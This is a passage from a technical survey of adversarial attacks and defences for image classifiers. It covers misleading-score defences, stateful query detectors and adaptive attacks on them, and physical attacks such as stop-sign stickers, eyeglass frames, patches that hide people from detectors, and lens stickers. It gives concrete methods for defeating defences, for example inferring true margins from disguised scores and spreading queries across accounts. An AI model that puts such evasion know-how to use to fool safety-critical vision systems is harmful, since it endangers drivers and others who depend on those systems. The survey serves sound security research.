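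An attacker's obvious response is to look for changes that seem to make the attack less effective. A later version of AAA therefore makes the returned scores alternately rise and fall. Fu and colleagues weakened that version too, with an attack that switches direction whenever it stops making progress.

Their own defence, Dashed Line Defense, makes the curve jump. Let $M$ be the true margin, $b$ the start of the interval it lies in, τ the length of the interval and $h$ a constant between 0 and 1. The defence cuts each interval into narrow bands and applies two formulas in alternate bands:

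$$\text{reported margin} = b + h\tau + (1-h)(M-b) \quad\text{or}\quad b + h\tau - h(M-b)$$

With τ = 6 and $h$ = 0.3, the values used in the tests, the defence reports a true margin of 4.0 as 0.60. If the attacker reduces the margin to 3.9, the reported value rises to 4.53, and at 3.8 it is 0.66. Both are higher than the original 0.60, so both improvements look like setbacks to the attacker, and the predicted label never changes.

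The table shows the accuracy that four versions of Square Attack left on the WideResNet-50, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Version of Square Attack | No defence | AAA, reversed | AAA, wave | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Switches direction when stuck | 5.9% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Accepts half of all apparent setbacks | 36.4% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
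| Accepts setbacks less often as it goes on (simulated annealing) | 58.1% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

Dashed Line has the highest worst-case accuracy, 60.9%. However, the attack that produced this figure is weak, since it left an undefended network with 58.1% accuracy. The result may therefore owe more to the attack than to the defence.

A better attack seems possible for anyone who knows τ and $h$. The first formula always gives a value in the top 70% of an interval and the second a value in the bottom 30%, so an attacker can tell from the reported margin which formula produced it. A reported margin of 0.60 must come from the second, so the true margin is (1.8 − 0.60)/0.3 = 4.0. None of the four attacks uses this method. If the attacker knows how the defence works, as Kerckhoffs' principle assumes, the protection depends only on keeping τ and $h$ secret, and an attacker might be able to estimate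 them from queries.

Fu and colleagues considered a version that picks between the formulas at random, but rejected it because an attacker could repeat a query until both answers appeared. They say this would take five queries on average, but if both formulas are equally likely to be picked, the average is three.

A defence can also choose the misleading scores afresh for each image. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, start from the true gradient of the margin, which the defender can compute. If $f$ is the true margin in confidence and $\tilde f$ the margin that the attacker sees, the defence looks for confidences $\tilde y$ that solve

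$$\min_{\tilde y} \; \big\langle \nabla_x f,\, \nabla_x \tilde f \big\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \hat y - \tilde y \rVert_1 \le 0.5$$

where $\hat y$ are the true confidences. A small or negative inner product means that the attacker's estimated gradient points away from the useful direction. The method solves this only approximately and adjusts the result if necessary to keep the top label. Because it contains no randomness, repeated queries return the same answer, and averaging cannot remove the bias.

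Javeri and colleagues tested gradient confusion against four score-based attacks with up to 1,000 queries per image. On a CIFAR-10 network, it cut the success rate of Square Attack under the ℓ∞ norm from 99.4% to 30.7%, and that of Bandits under the ℓ2 norm from 82.7% to 0.9%. It also cut the success rate of SignAttack, which estimates only the signs of the gradient, from 99.0% to 14.5%, and that of BruSLeAttack, which changes only a few pixels, from 79.8% to 38.6%. Its advantage over other defences was less consistent on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer for ImageNet, where ℓ∞ Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of images against gradient confusion and on 26.7% against the wave version of AAA.

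They also tried two adaptive versions of Square Attack on ViT-B/16, one that averages ten answers and one that reverses direction when progress stalls. The better of the two succeeded on 30.1% of images against gradient confusion and 40.5% against AAA. The ordinary attack succeeded on 33.8% against gradient confusion, so if the budgets were the same, neither adaptation helped against this defence. An attack designed for it might do considerably better.

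This protection also affects honest users. Inference takes about 15% longer, and the reported confidences differ from the true ones by 0.58 on average in ℓ1 distance, equivalent to moving 29 percentage points of confidence from some classes to others. This matters to anyone who uses the confidences to decide when a person should check the result.

None of these score-shaping methods affects an attacker who ignores the scores, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge, and DPAttack needed only about 20 label-only queries on commercial services. Misleading scores should be most useful against targeted attacks, which take far more queries when the attacker works from labels alone, but both teams tested only untargeted attacks.

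### Watching one account at a time

Stateful detection leaves the answers alone and looks for the pattern of queries that an attack produces. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the first detector of this kind, which works as follows:

1. A neural network, the encoder, turns each incoming image into a list of 256 numbers. The service stores this list in the account's history instead of the image.
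2. For each new query, the service finds the 50 most similar entries in that history and computes their average distance from the new one.
3. If the average falls below a threshold, the service raises an alarm, cancels the account and clears the history.

The encoder has to recognise an image even after someone has rotated or brightened it. Its training loss for two pairs of images is

$$\lVert e_i - e_p \rVert_2^2 + \max\big(0,\; m^2 - \lVert e_j - e_n \rVert_2^2\big)$$

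The first term pulls together $e_i$ and $e_p$, the encodings of an image and an altered copy of it. The second term pushes apart $e_j$ and $e_n$, the encodings of two different images, until the distance between them is at least $m$.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images would trigger an alarm if someone sent them all in random order. An honest customer would face about one false alarm per thousand queries, which is a lot if each alarm closes an account. Chen and colleagues accept that a real service may need a lower rate.

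In targeted, label-only attacks against the detector, NES took an average of 325,200 queries and set off 6,377 alarms, while the Boundary Attack took 14,720 queries and set off 288. Both attacks set off about one alarm per 51 queries. The detector needs 50 earlier queries before it can raise an alarm, so it caught the attacks almost as early as it could each time. Both attacks still succeeded on every image because the attacker opened another account after each alarm.

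The protection therefore depends on the price of accounts. An attacker could even spread the Boundary Attack's queries over 301 accounts, with at most 49 queries each, and never set off an alarm. Short attacks are a bigger problem, because one that needs only 20 queries ends before the detector has enough past queries to compare.

Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who disguise each query, for example by shifting the image or changing its brightness, to make it look new to the detector without changing its label. Every disguised version of NES still set off at least a hundred alarms on average.

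### Fingerprints shared across accounts

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, assume that the attacker has as many accounts as they need. Their detector keeps a single history for the whole service:

1. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, for example into bins of 50 levels, so that 112 and 118 count as the same value.
2. It cuts the rounded values into overlapping segments and applies a one-way hash to each. This is a function that always gives the same output for the same segment, but whose output does not reveal the segment.
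3. It keeps 50 of these hashes as the image's fingerprint.
4. It compares the fingerprint with those of all earlier queries from all accounts. If the number of hashes in common with any one of them exceeds a threshold, the service rejects the query.
5. It clears the history at regular intervals, such as once a day.

Successive queries in an attack differ so little that many of their segments are identical after rounding and produce the same hashes. Looking up a hash takes about the same time no matter how many the service has stored, so the method is practical for large services.

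Blacklight detected most attacks within two to six queries. The Boundary Attack took just under 40 on average, because it starts from a picture of something else. For all the other attacks, Blacklight flagged over 90% of the queries. The account-based detector flagged less than 2%, because it clears its history after each alarm and so raises only one alarm in 51 queries. No attack succeeded when the service rejected every query Blacklight flagged, whereas a persistent attacker succeeded 78% to 100% of the time against the account-based detector.

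Li and colleagues also simulated attackers who obtained a perfect gradient from every query and so needed very few queries. Blacklight detected 81% of the PGD-style attacks that used these gradients. An attacker could instead wait for the daily reset between queries, but Li and colleagues estimate that even the fastest successful attack would then take about three years.

### When attackers learn from rejections

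These results did not hold against attacks designed for the detectors. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) adapted six common query attacks and ran them against four detectors, including the account-based one and Blacklight. The detectors were active throughout, and the attacker didn't know which one the service used, or whether it used any. Adapting the attacks raised their success rate against the best detector from nearly 0% to almost 100% on several datasets, with query numbers that Feng and colleagues consider practical.

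The attack exploited the information in the detectors' rejections. A rejection shows the attacker that a query was too similar to an earlier one, and enough rejections show roughly where the limit lies. Feng and colleagues modified the detectors in several ways to counter this, but the attack's success rate stayed high.

A defender could lower the limit so that less similar images raise alarms, but honest customers would then set off more alarms too. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper bounds on how well a broad class of these detectors can detect attacks at a given rate of false alarms. A detector can avoid this trade-off only by using something other than similarity.

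### Harmless images that look alike

If a shop sends a frame from its fixed security camera to a classifier every few seconds, most of the frames will have nearly the same background, and a similarity detector will flag them as an attack. If the detector uses a history shared by all accounts, two customers who upload the same popular photograph will also match.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, add a test of the order in which the confidences arrive. An attacker chooses each query in the light of earlier answers, so the confidence in the original class tends to drift as the attack goes on. In camera frames, they expect it to fluctuate without a trend. Their detector first collects similar queries, using a looser limit than Blacklight and some secret randomness in the rounding. Once it has at least 15, it applies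 the Ljung–Box test, a standard check for correlation over time:

$$Q = n(n+2) \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\hat\rho_k^2}{n-k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of queries and $\hat\rho_k$ is the correlation between confidences $k$ queries apart. $Q$ is small when the confidences fluctuate independently and large when they drift steadily. The service can run this test on confidences it never shows the user.

Lee and colleagues compared the detectors on sequences of 50 queries, with 100 sequences of each kind. The table shows how many sequences each detector flagged on ImageNet. The tuned version of Blacklight uses settings they chose to maximise its accuracy.

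| Sequence | Blacklight, default | Blacklight, tuned | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries from five attacks | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Random photographs | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| One photograph with random noise | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Successive camera frames | 96 | 0 | 0 |

Blacklight can thus avoid false alarms on camera frames only by missing more than half of the attacks. The added test appears to solve this problem, at least for these cameras. It might work less well at dusk, when the gradually darkening picture could make the confidences drift much as an attack does.

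In a separate test, Lee and colleagues mixed attack queries into a longer stream of ordinary ones. Their detector found the attacks within 45 queries on average on ImageNet and 20 on CIFAR-10. That is quick compared with the thousands of queries many attacks need, but too slow to stop an attack that succeeds in 20.

The evidence that the new detector withstands adaptive attacks is weaker. Lee and colleagues ran two of the adapted attacks from Feng and colleagues on 20 images per dataset, and neither succeeded within 50,000 queries. No successes in 20 images is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. Against the default Blacklight, the same attacks succeeded on only 35% and 55% of ImageNet images and on none of the CIFAR-10 images. Feng and colleagues reported almost 100% for their best attacks, so Lee and colleagues may have run weaker versions. They also tested only the similarity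 stage this way, so it is unknown how well the timing test would work against an attacker who tried to hide the drift.

### A single transferred image

A transfer attack may need no trial queries, and the one image it submits resembles no earlier query to the service. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their detector cannot, by definition, catch such an attack. Altering the service's scores doesn't help either, because the attacker never uses them. An attacker who needs to get only one of a thousand forbidden pictures past a filter can perturb them all on a surrogate model and submit each once, and the pictures need not resemble one another.

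The designers of both detectors suggest combining them with ensemble adversarial training, which protects against some transfer attacks. Li and colleagues also considered transfer attacks a minor threat because their success rates were low, especially for targeted attacks on large models. More recent attacks on commercial vision-language models make that view harder to defend. Altering answers or recording queries does not change whether the model classifies a transferred image correctly, and the attack's success depends on that classification.

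## Physical attacks: perturbations that survive printing, distance and angle

In all the attacks described so far, the attacker sends an image file to the model. An attacker who wants to fool a security camera or a car can only change an object or its surroundings, and a camera then turns the scene into the pixels that the model receives. A physical adversarial example is an object or scene made or altered so that a model misclassifies pictures of it, although a person would still recognise what they show.

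### From the object to the pixels

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, a survey of over 100 studies, divide the path from the attacker's design to the model into two steps. In manufacturing, the attacker turns a digital pattern into an object, for instance with a printer. In re-sampling, a camera turns the object back into pixels. If $\mathcal{M}$ stands for manufacturing, $\mathcal{R}$ for re-sampling and $c$ for the conditions at the time, such as the weather, the model receives

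$$x^{adv} = x + \mathcal{R}\big(\mathcal{M}(\delta),\, c\big)$$

instead of $x + \delta$. The pattern can change in several ways along this path:

- A printer can produce only some colours, and it reproduces even those inexactly.
- Daylight, shade and lamps change the brightness and contrast of the pattern.
- The distance to the camera determines how many pixels the object fills, and the angle distorts its shape.
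- The sensor adds noise and blur, and it may not register very faint patterns at all.
- Software crops and resizes the picture, so the pattern rarely lands on exactly the pixels for which the attacker computed it.

The attacker also loses control of the background. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* that someone can put stickers on a road sign but cannot alter what is behind it.

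*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) compared the distortion from printing and scanning with the size of a typical digital perturbation. Its digital attack on a face-recognition network changed the pixels of the face by an average of 1.7. Printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, over 13 times as much.

### Printing and photographing adversarial images

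Many ordinary adversarial examples survive printing, although that comparison suggests they should not. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, attacked Inception v3 with full access to its parameters and did nothing to prepare the images for a camera. They printed the altered photographs beside the originals on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a phone. Software used QR codes in the corners of each sheet to straighten the photo and cut out each picture. They worked in normal indoor light and pointed the phone roughly straight at the page, without controlling the distance or angle precisely.

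They compared three attacks. The first was the single gradient-sign step. The second repeated that step with a step size of one level out of 255, much like PGD. The third was a targeted version that aimed for the class to which the model gave the lowest probability, so that the model might label a dog as an aeroplane instead of another breed of dog.

To measure how many adversarial examples a transformation $t$ undoes, they defined the destruction rate:

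$$d = \frac{\text{number of images with } C(x) = y,\; C(x^{adv}) \neq y,\; C(t(x^{adv})) = y}{\text{number of images with } C(x) = y,\; C(x^{adv}) \neq y}$$

The destruction rate is the fraction of successful digital attacks that a transformation undoes, so that the model classifies the image correctly again. An attack is successful if the model classified the original image correctly but misclassifies the altered one. If an attack fools the model on 80 images and photographing the prints restores the right label on 10, the destruction rate is 12.5%.

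For each attack and budget, they drew 102 images at random. They also assembled a prefiltered set of 102 images for which the digital attack had already worked, with at least 80% confidence. This set represents an attacker who tests images on a computer first and prints only the most promising ones. The table gives the results at ε = 16/255, and its first three columns of figures show accuracy on the randomly drawn images.

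| Attack | Clean, printed | Adversarial, digital | Adversarial, printed | Destruction rate, random | Destruction rate, prefiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Iterative | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Least likely class | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

Photographing the printed images barely changed accuracy under the one-step attack. A few images recovered their correct label, but the camera also caused new errors, and it lowered accuracy on clean images from 85.3% to 79.8%. The least-likely-class attack was by far the strongest on digital images but the weakest after printing and photographing. Photographing undid small perturbations more often, including 61.1% of the successful one-step attacks on random images at ε = 2/255.

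Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative attacks are fragile because they rely on subtle combinations of exact pixel values. If an attack raises one pixel by 16 levels and lowers its neighbour by 16, a lens blur that replaces each pixel with the average of the two cancels the change. The same blur would preserve a change that raised both pixels by 16. Tests with single transformations fit this explanation. Changes of brightness and contrast, which affect neighbouring pixels alike, undid less than 5% of the one-step and iterative attacks and less than 20% of the least-likely-class attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80% or 90% of the attacks that took many steps.

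One-step examples prefiltered for high confidence in digital form survived more often than randomly chosen ones, as one would expect, but prefiltered iterative examples survived less often than randomly chosen ones. Iterative attacks probably reach high confidence by fitting the exact image file, much as a transfer attack can overfit to its surrogate model.

This experiment used mild conditions, with flat sheets, a short distance and a nearly frontal view. The destruction rate also counts any wrong label as a surviving attack, so it does not measure how often the least-likely-class images were still classified as the attacker's chosen class. Kurakin and colleagues also fooled a phone app that used a different model, but only in a demonstration with several prints.

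### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built the distortions into the attack. An ordinary targeted attack looks for the image $x'$ that maximises the log of the model's confidence in the target class:

$$\max_{x'} \; \log P(y^* \mid x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

This is the right objective if the model receives $x'$ itself. With a camera in between, the model receives $t(x')$, where $t$ is a transformation such as a rotation or a change of light. The attacker cannot predict the transformation but can describe the likely range as a probability distribution $T$. The attacker then maximises the average over this distribution. The limit changes as well, because what counts is how different the object looks after the transformation:

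$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y^* \mid t(x'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big] \le \varepsilon$$

Here $d$ measures distance. The method is called expectation over transformation (EOT). At each step, the attacker draws random transformations, computes the gradient through each and follows the average. In practice, Athalye and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a penalty, λ times the distance, and measured distance in a colour space that roughly matches human perception.

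The linear example from the first section shows what this robustness costs. Many transformations, including shifts and rotations, have the form $t(x) = A_t x + b_t$, where $A_t$ is a matrix. On average, a perturbation δ then moves a linear score by

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[w^\top A_t\, \delta\big] = \bar w^\top \delta, \qquad \bar w = \mathbb{E}_t\big[A_t^\top w\big]$$

The best perturbation follows the signs of $\bar w$, the weights averaged over all views. If a spot on the object has a positive weight in one view and a negative weight in another, the weights mostly cancel, and changing that spot helps the attacker little. If averaging reduces the weights to a quarter of their size, the worst-case shift in the score falls from 4.7 to 1.2. This smaller shift lowers a confidence of 90% only to 73%, and the attacker needs a perturbation four times as large to get the original shift back. Athalye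 and colleagues report the same tendency in deep networks, where a wider range of transformations generally required a larger perturbation.

They first tested EOT on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a random target class, and applied 1,000 random transformations to each resulting adversarial image. The transformations rotated the image by up to 22.5° in either direction, rescaled it, moved it, changed its brightness and added noise.

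For solid objects, the attacker optimises the texture (the colour pattern on the surface), and $t$ renders the object from a random position. Once the pose and lighting are fixed, each rendered pixel is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the transformation again has the form $A_t x + b_t$. Athalye and colleagues modified a standard renderer to supply the matrix for each pose. They made 20 textures for each of ten objects, one per target class, and rendered all 200 from 100 viewpoints each.

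Finally, they 3D-printed a turtle that Inception v3 was meant to classify as a rifle and a baseball that it was meant to classify as an espresso. The printer's colours varied from one print to the next, so they added random colour errors to the distribution, along with camera noise and lighting from half to double the normal brightness. They then walked around each object and took 100 photos.

| Test | Target class | Another wrong class | Correct class |
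|---|---|---|---|
| Flat images, simulated | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Solid objects, simulated | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle, photographed | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Printed baseball, photographed | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Inception v3 classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly in every photo. When the model did not label the altered turtle a "rifle", it often labelled it a "revolver" or a "holster", so the texture seems to have pushed the model towards a group of related classes.

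The photos show how reliably these two objects worked, but two objects give little evidence of how often the method succeeds. The simulated results varied widely between objects, with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points.

EOT is also useful against digital defences that randomly transform each input before classifying it. An attacker can include the defence's transformations in $T$ and average over them.

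### Stickers on stop signs

Athalye and colleagues made their objects from scratch, whereas someone attacking road signs has to alter a real sign without making it look suspicious. Eykholt and colleagues confined the perturbation to a few stickers that resemble graffiti, which drivers are used to ignoring. Their attack minimises

$$\lambda \lVert m \cdot \delta \rVert_p \;+\; \text{NPS}(m \cdot \delta) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\Big[ L\big(\theta,\; x_i + T_i(m \cdot \delta),\; y^*\big) \Big]$$

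The mask $m$ is one where the attacker may put a sticker and zero elsewhere, which keeps the perturbation on the sign. The last term is the loss for the target class, averaged over pictures $x_i$ of the sign, and $T_i$ moves and rotates the stickers to match each picture. Eykholt and colleagues used real photographs taken at different distances, at different angles and in different light, as well as computer-altered copies. They preferred this mixture because simulated transformations alone may miss some physical effects.

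To find good places for the stickers, they first ran the attack over the whole sign with an ℓ1 penalty, which favours a few concentrated changes over many scattered ones. This showed which areas the classifier was most sensitive to. They then designed a mask for those areas and ran the attack again.

The middle term is the non-printability score, which Sharif and colleagues had introduced. If $P$ is a set of colours that the printer can produce, the score adds up, over all colours $\hat p$ in the sticker,

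$$\text{NPS} = \sum_{\hat p} \; \prod_{p \in P} |\hat p - p|$$

The product is zero if the colour exactly matches a printable colour and small if it is close to a printable one. Minimising the score therefore pushes the design towards colours the printer can reproduce accurately.

Eykholt and colleagues tested the attack on two classifiers they had trained, one on US road signs and one mainly on German ones. In the lab, they photographed each altered stop sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60°. Outdoors, they filmed the sign from a car approaching on a straight road at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame. They counted the attack as successful only if the classifier reported the chosen speed limit.

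| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Lab photos | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the whole sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |
| Stickers in the form of graffiti words | US signs | 66.7% | – |

The 100% for the black and white stickers includes some narrow results. From 5 feet away at a 45° angle, for example, the classifier had 37% confidence in "speed limit 45" and 31% in "stop".

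The researchers also cropped the sign out of every picture by hand, so the stickers always appeared in nearly the same place in the classifier's input. With random crops that contained most or all of the sign, the stickers produced the chosen speed limit about 70% of the time on the US classifier and 60% on the German one. The classifiers gave a wrong label 90% and 100% of the time, respectively, which could be dangerous even when it wasn't the chosen one. A car has to find the sign before it can classify it, so tests on commercial cars are better evidence of the risk on the road than these rates. The method also worked on Inception v3, a classifier the researchers had not trained. A single sticker made it label a microwave as a phone from nine of ten positions.

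### Printed eyeglass frames

The attack by Sharif and colleagues restricts the perturbation to a pair of eyeglass frames, which cover about 6.5% of the picture. Glasses are easy to put on and attract no attention, and the wearer can plausibly claim that any mistake was an accident. The attacker optimises one colour pattern across a set of photos of their own face, moving and tilting the frames slightly at each step because real glasses shift.

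Besides the printability score, the objective includes a smoothness term called total variation:

$$TV(\delta) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(\delta_{i,j} - \delta_{i+1,j})^2 + (\delta_{i,j} - \delta_{i,j+1})^2}$$

Total variation is high when neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and a camera fails to record such differences. Sharif and colleagues also printed a colour chart and photographed it to learn how the printer changed each colour, then sent the printer whichever colour would come out closest to the one they wanted. This works only if the printer makes the same errors every time, whereas EOT can allow for errors that vary.

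Three of the researchers wore the frames, which cost about 22 cents a pair to print.

The three wearers posed in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera and with neutral expressions. One target network recognised ten people and the other 143, and both groups included all three wearers.

In a dodging attack, the wearer only wants the network to identify them as someone else. This worked in at least 97% of photos in five of the six combinations of wearer and network. In the sixth, the wearer needed larger frames to reach 80%, perhaps because he was the only one of the three who had worn glasses in the training photos.

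An impersonation attack succeeds only if the network identifies the attacker as a particular person, whom the researchers chose at random. Two of the six attempts succeeded in every photo, two in about 88% and two in about 16%. In digital tests on these networks, the frames had achieved every impersonation. Requiring a minimum confidence for a match lowered the two 88% rates to 48% and 75%, and the two 16% rates to zero.

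The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) treats the glasses as the original model for physical attacks on face recognition. Later attacks put the pattern on face masks and medical bandages. In *Adversarial Generative Nets*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to generate frames that look more like real ones. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) also describes attacks that use a 3D-printed texture worn on the face or a pattern of light projected onto it.

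### Patches that work in any scene

A sticker computed for one stop sign is of little use on a microwave. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a pattern that works next to almost anything. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern confined to one region, with no limit on how strongly it alters that region. If $A(p, x, l, t)$ is the image $x$ with the patch $p$ pasted in at location $l$ after a transformation $t$, the attacker looks for

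$$\hat p = \arg\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, t,\, l}\big[\log P(y^* \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

The patch attack is EOT with two changes. First, it also averages over many different images and locations, so the patch cannot depend on what else is in the picture. Second, the attacker limits the size of the patch instead of requiring the altered image to stay close to the original, so a pixel under the patch can change from black to white, a difference of 255 levels.

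An attacker who accepts a visible pattern can reuse it. One person can compute a patch, and others can print and use it without knowing the scene, the lighting or the camera angle. In the best-known demonstration, a classifier labelled a photo of a banana on a table as a banana with 97% confidence. After Brown and colleagues put a printed patch on the table, the classifier labelled the scene as a toaster with 99% confidence. The patch worked much better than an equally large picture of a real toaster.

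The researchers think the attack works because a classifier must assign one label even to a photo of several objects. It therefore learns to pick the most prominent object, and the patch is more prominent to the model than any real object. The patch had to be larger to fool models that the attacker had not used to compute it. It fooled a commercial phone app only when it filled a significant part of the picture, though the researchers had not included a printability term when computing it.

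People can see the patch, but they may mistake it for art, and many systems run without anyone checking their inputs. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes a later patch of this kind aimed at automatic checkouts.

### Hiding people from detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in a picture, instead of choosing one label for the whole image. Brown and colleagues therefore expected a detector to report a toaster where the patch was and still report the other objects. To hide an object from a detector, an attacker has to suppress the detection of that object.

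An early attempt, DPatch, worked only on digital images. According to *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019), the patch's colours could fall outside the range of valid pixel values, so it could not be printed.

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, made a printable patch that hides people from the detector YOLOv2. People are harder to hide than stop signs because they differ in clothing, size and posture. The detector proposes many boxes and gives each an objectness score, its confidence that the box contains any object, as well as a score for each class. The researchers trained the patch to minimise the highest objectness score in the image, plus the printability and smoothness penalties used for the eyeglass frames. During training, they pasted it onto pedestrians in photographs, randomly varying its rotation, size, noise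 and brightness.

They then pasted patches onto a separate set of photographs and counted how many people the detector still found, out of those it had found without a patch:

| Patch | People still detected |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Trained to lower the "person" score | 77.6% |
| Trained to lower the product of both scores | 39.3% |
| Trained to lower objectness | 26.5% |

The patches that targeted the "person" score tended to make the detector assign people to another class. One of them came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. Lowering the objectness score worked better because it removed the bounding box altogether.

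All these figures come from digital tests. Thys and colleagues also printed the patch on cardboard about 40 centimetres square and filmed people holding it in front of them. They report that it generally worked well but give no success rate, and the position of the cardboard mattered a great deal. The patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a very different design.

They suggested printing the pattern on a T-shirt as the next step. A printed shirt is easier to carry than a flat patch, but its pattern is harder to design because cloth stretches and folds in ways that rotating and resizing a flat square does not reproduce. The attacker has to add these deformations to the distribution $T$. Wang and colleagues list T-shirts and hats among the carriers used in later attacks, and *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes camouflage made of several patches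 and meant to hide any person from Faster R-CNN.

### A sticker on the camera lens

Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, left the object alone and put a nearly transparent sticker with a few small dots on the lens. A dot this close to the lens is far out of focus and appears in the picture as a large, faint blur. If γ is the colour of the dot, each pixel becomes

$$(1 - \alpha)\, x + \alpha\, \gamma$$

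where α is largest at the centre of the blur and fades towards its edge. The attacker cannot draw fine patterns this way, and every picture gets the same dots, wherever the object is.

Li and colleagues first photographed 50 real dots to learn what blurs the camera would produce, and used the results to fix the size, opacity and softness of the dots in the attack. The attack could then choose only each dot's position and colour. It took one dot at a time, tried ten colours at each of 2,025 positions and kept the best combination, then fine-tuned the positions with gradients.

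They tested stickers with six dots on five videos of 1,000 frames each, which showed a keyboard, a street sign or a mug from different angles. On average, the ResNet-50 classifier gave the attacker's chosen label, such as "mouse" for the keyboard, in 52.5% of frames and the correct label in 27%. The paper gives no accuracy for these videos without a sticker, so the unusual angles may have caused some of the errors, but they would be unlikely to produce the chosen label so often.

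The lens sticker does not quite fit the definition of a physical adversarial example as an altered object or scene, because the keyboard and its surroundings are unchanged. But the attacker still cannot control the pixels directly, and the pattern must still survive printing and optics. It is therefore more useful to call an attack physical if the attacker makes every change before the camera records the light. This definition includes stickers, glasses, projected light and dots on the lens, but excludes edits to the recorded file.

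The threat model is different because the attacker needs access to the lens. Someone with that access could just cover the lens, so a sticker makes sense only for an attacker who wants the camera to appear to work normally. One sticker can affect every object of the chosen class that passes the camera, including objects the attacker could never touch.

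## How physical attacks fare against deployed systems

A deployed system includes more than a model. A car's software, for example, combines many camera frames before it displays a sign or brakes, and a wrong decision does not always hurt anyone. Calling an attack dangerous therefore implies three things: the model errs on a frame, the system then acts wrongly, and harm follows. Nearly all the results in the previous section support only the first. Researchers test whole cars where nobody can get hurt, so their results support at most the first two.

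### The 2017 dispute over stop signs

Eykholt and colleagues fooled classifiers by putting stickers on stop signs, but those classifiers received hand-cropped pictures. A car needs an object detector to find the sign first, and four researchers at the University of Illinois doubted that any such attack would work on a detector in a moving car.

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues photographed real stop signs from a car window and used white-box attacks to alter the pictures until the detector YOLO found nothing in them. They printed 100 signs in each version on A4 paper and photographed the sheets from two distances, equivalent to a few metres from a full-size sign.

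| Printed sign | Detected from 0.5 m | Detected from 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| One gradient-sign step | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative attack | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS, which looks for a small change | 34% | 33% |

The attacks had no visible effect from 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues concluded that a car would misread an altered sign only within a small range of distances, and would make the right decision most of the time.

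The results do not fully support that conclusion. YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs from 1.5 metres, so an attack had little room to reduce detection further. The researchers also showed YOLO 30 printed signs altered to fool a traffic-sign classifier. The one-step attack reduced detection from 67% to 47% at the shorter distance and from 30% to 7% (about nine signs to two) at the longer one. Its pattern was coarser than the others, so it was easier to see from further away. Distance can therefore help an attack as well as hinder it. None of the attacks was optimised over a range of distances, as it would be with expectation over transformation (EOT).

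In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the pictures and videos that Eykholt and colleagues had made (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*). Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues gave no detection rates because they considered the effect too strong to need a statistical test.

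They attributed this to cropping. A tight crop, resized to 32 × 32 pixels, removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector draws its own boxes imprecisely, so a pattern has to work at many positions within the box. The detector also processes the sign's surroundings, and it processes the sign at a higher resolution. Each YOLO prediction uses at least 64 × 64 pixels.

Lu and colleagues had a fair objection to treating results on classifiers as results on cars. Their experiment did not test how well detectors resist attack, because Eykholt and colleagues had computed the stickers for two small classifiers. Using the stickers on YOLO amounted to a transfer attack between very different models. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, not that detectors were immune.

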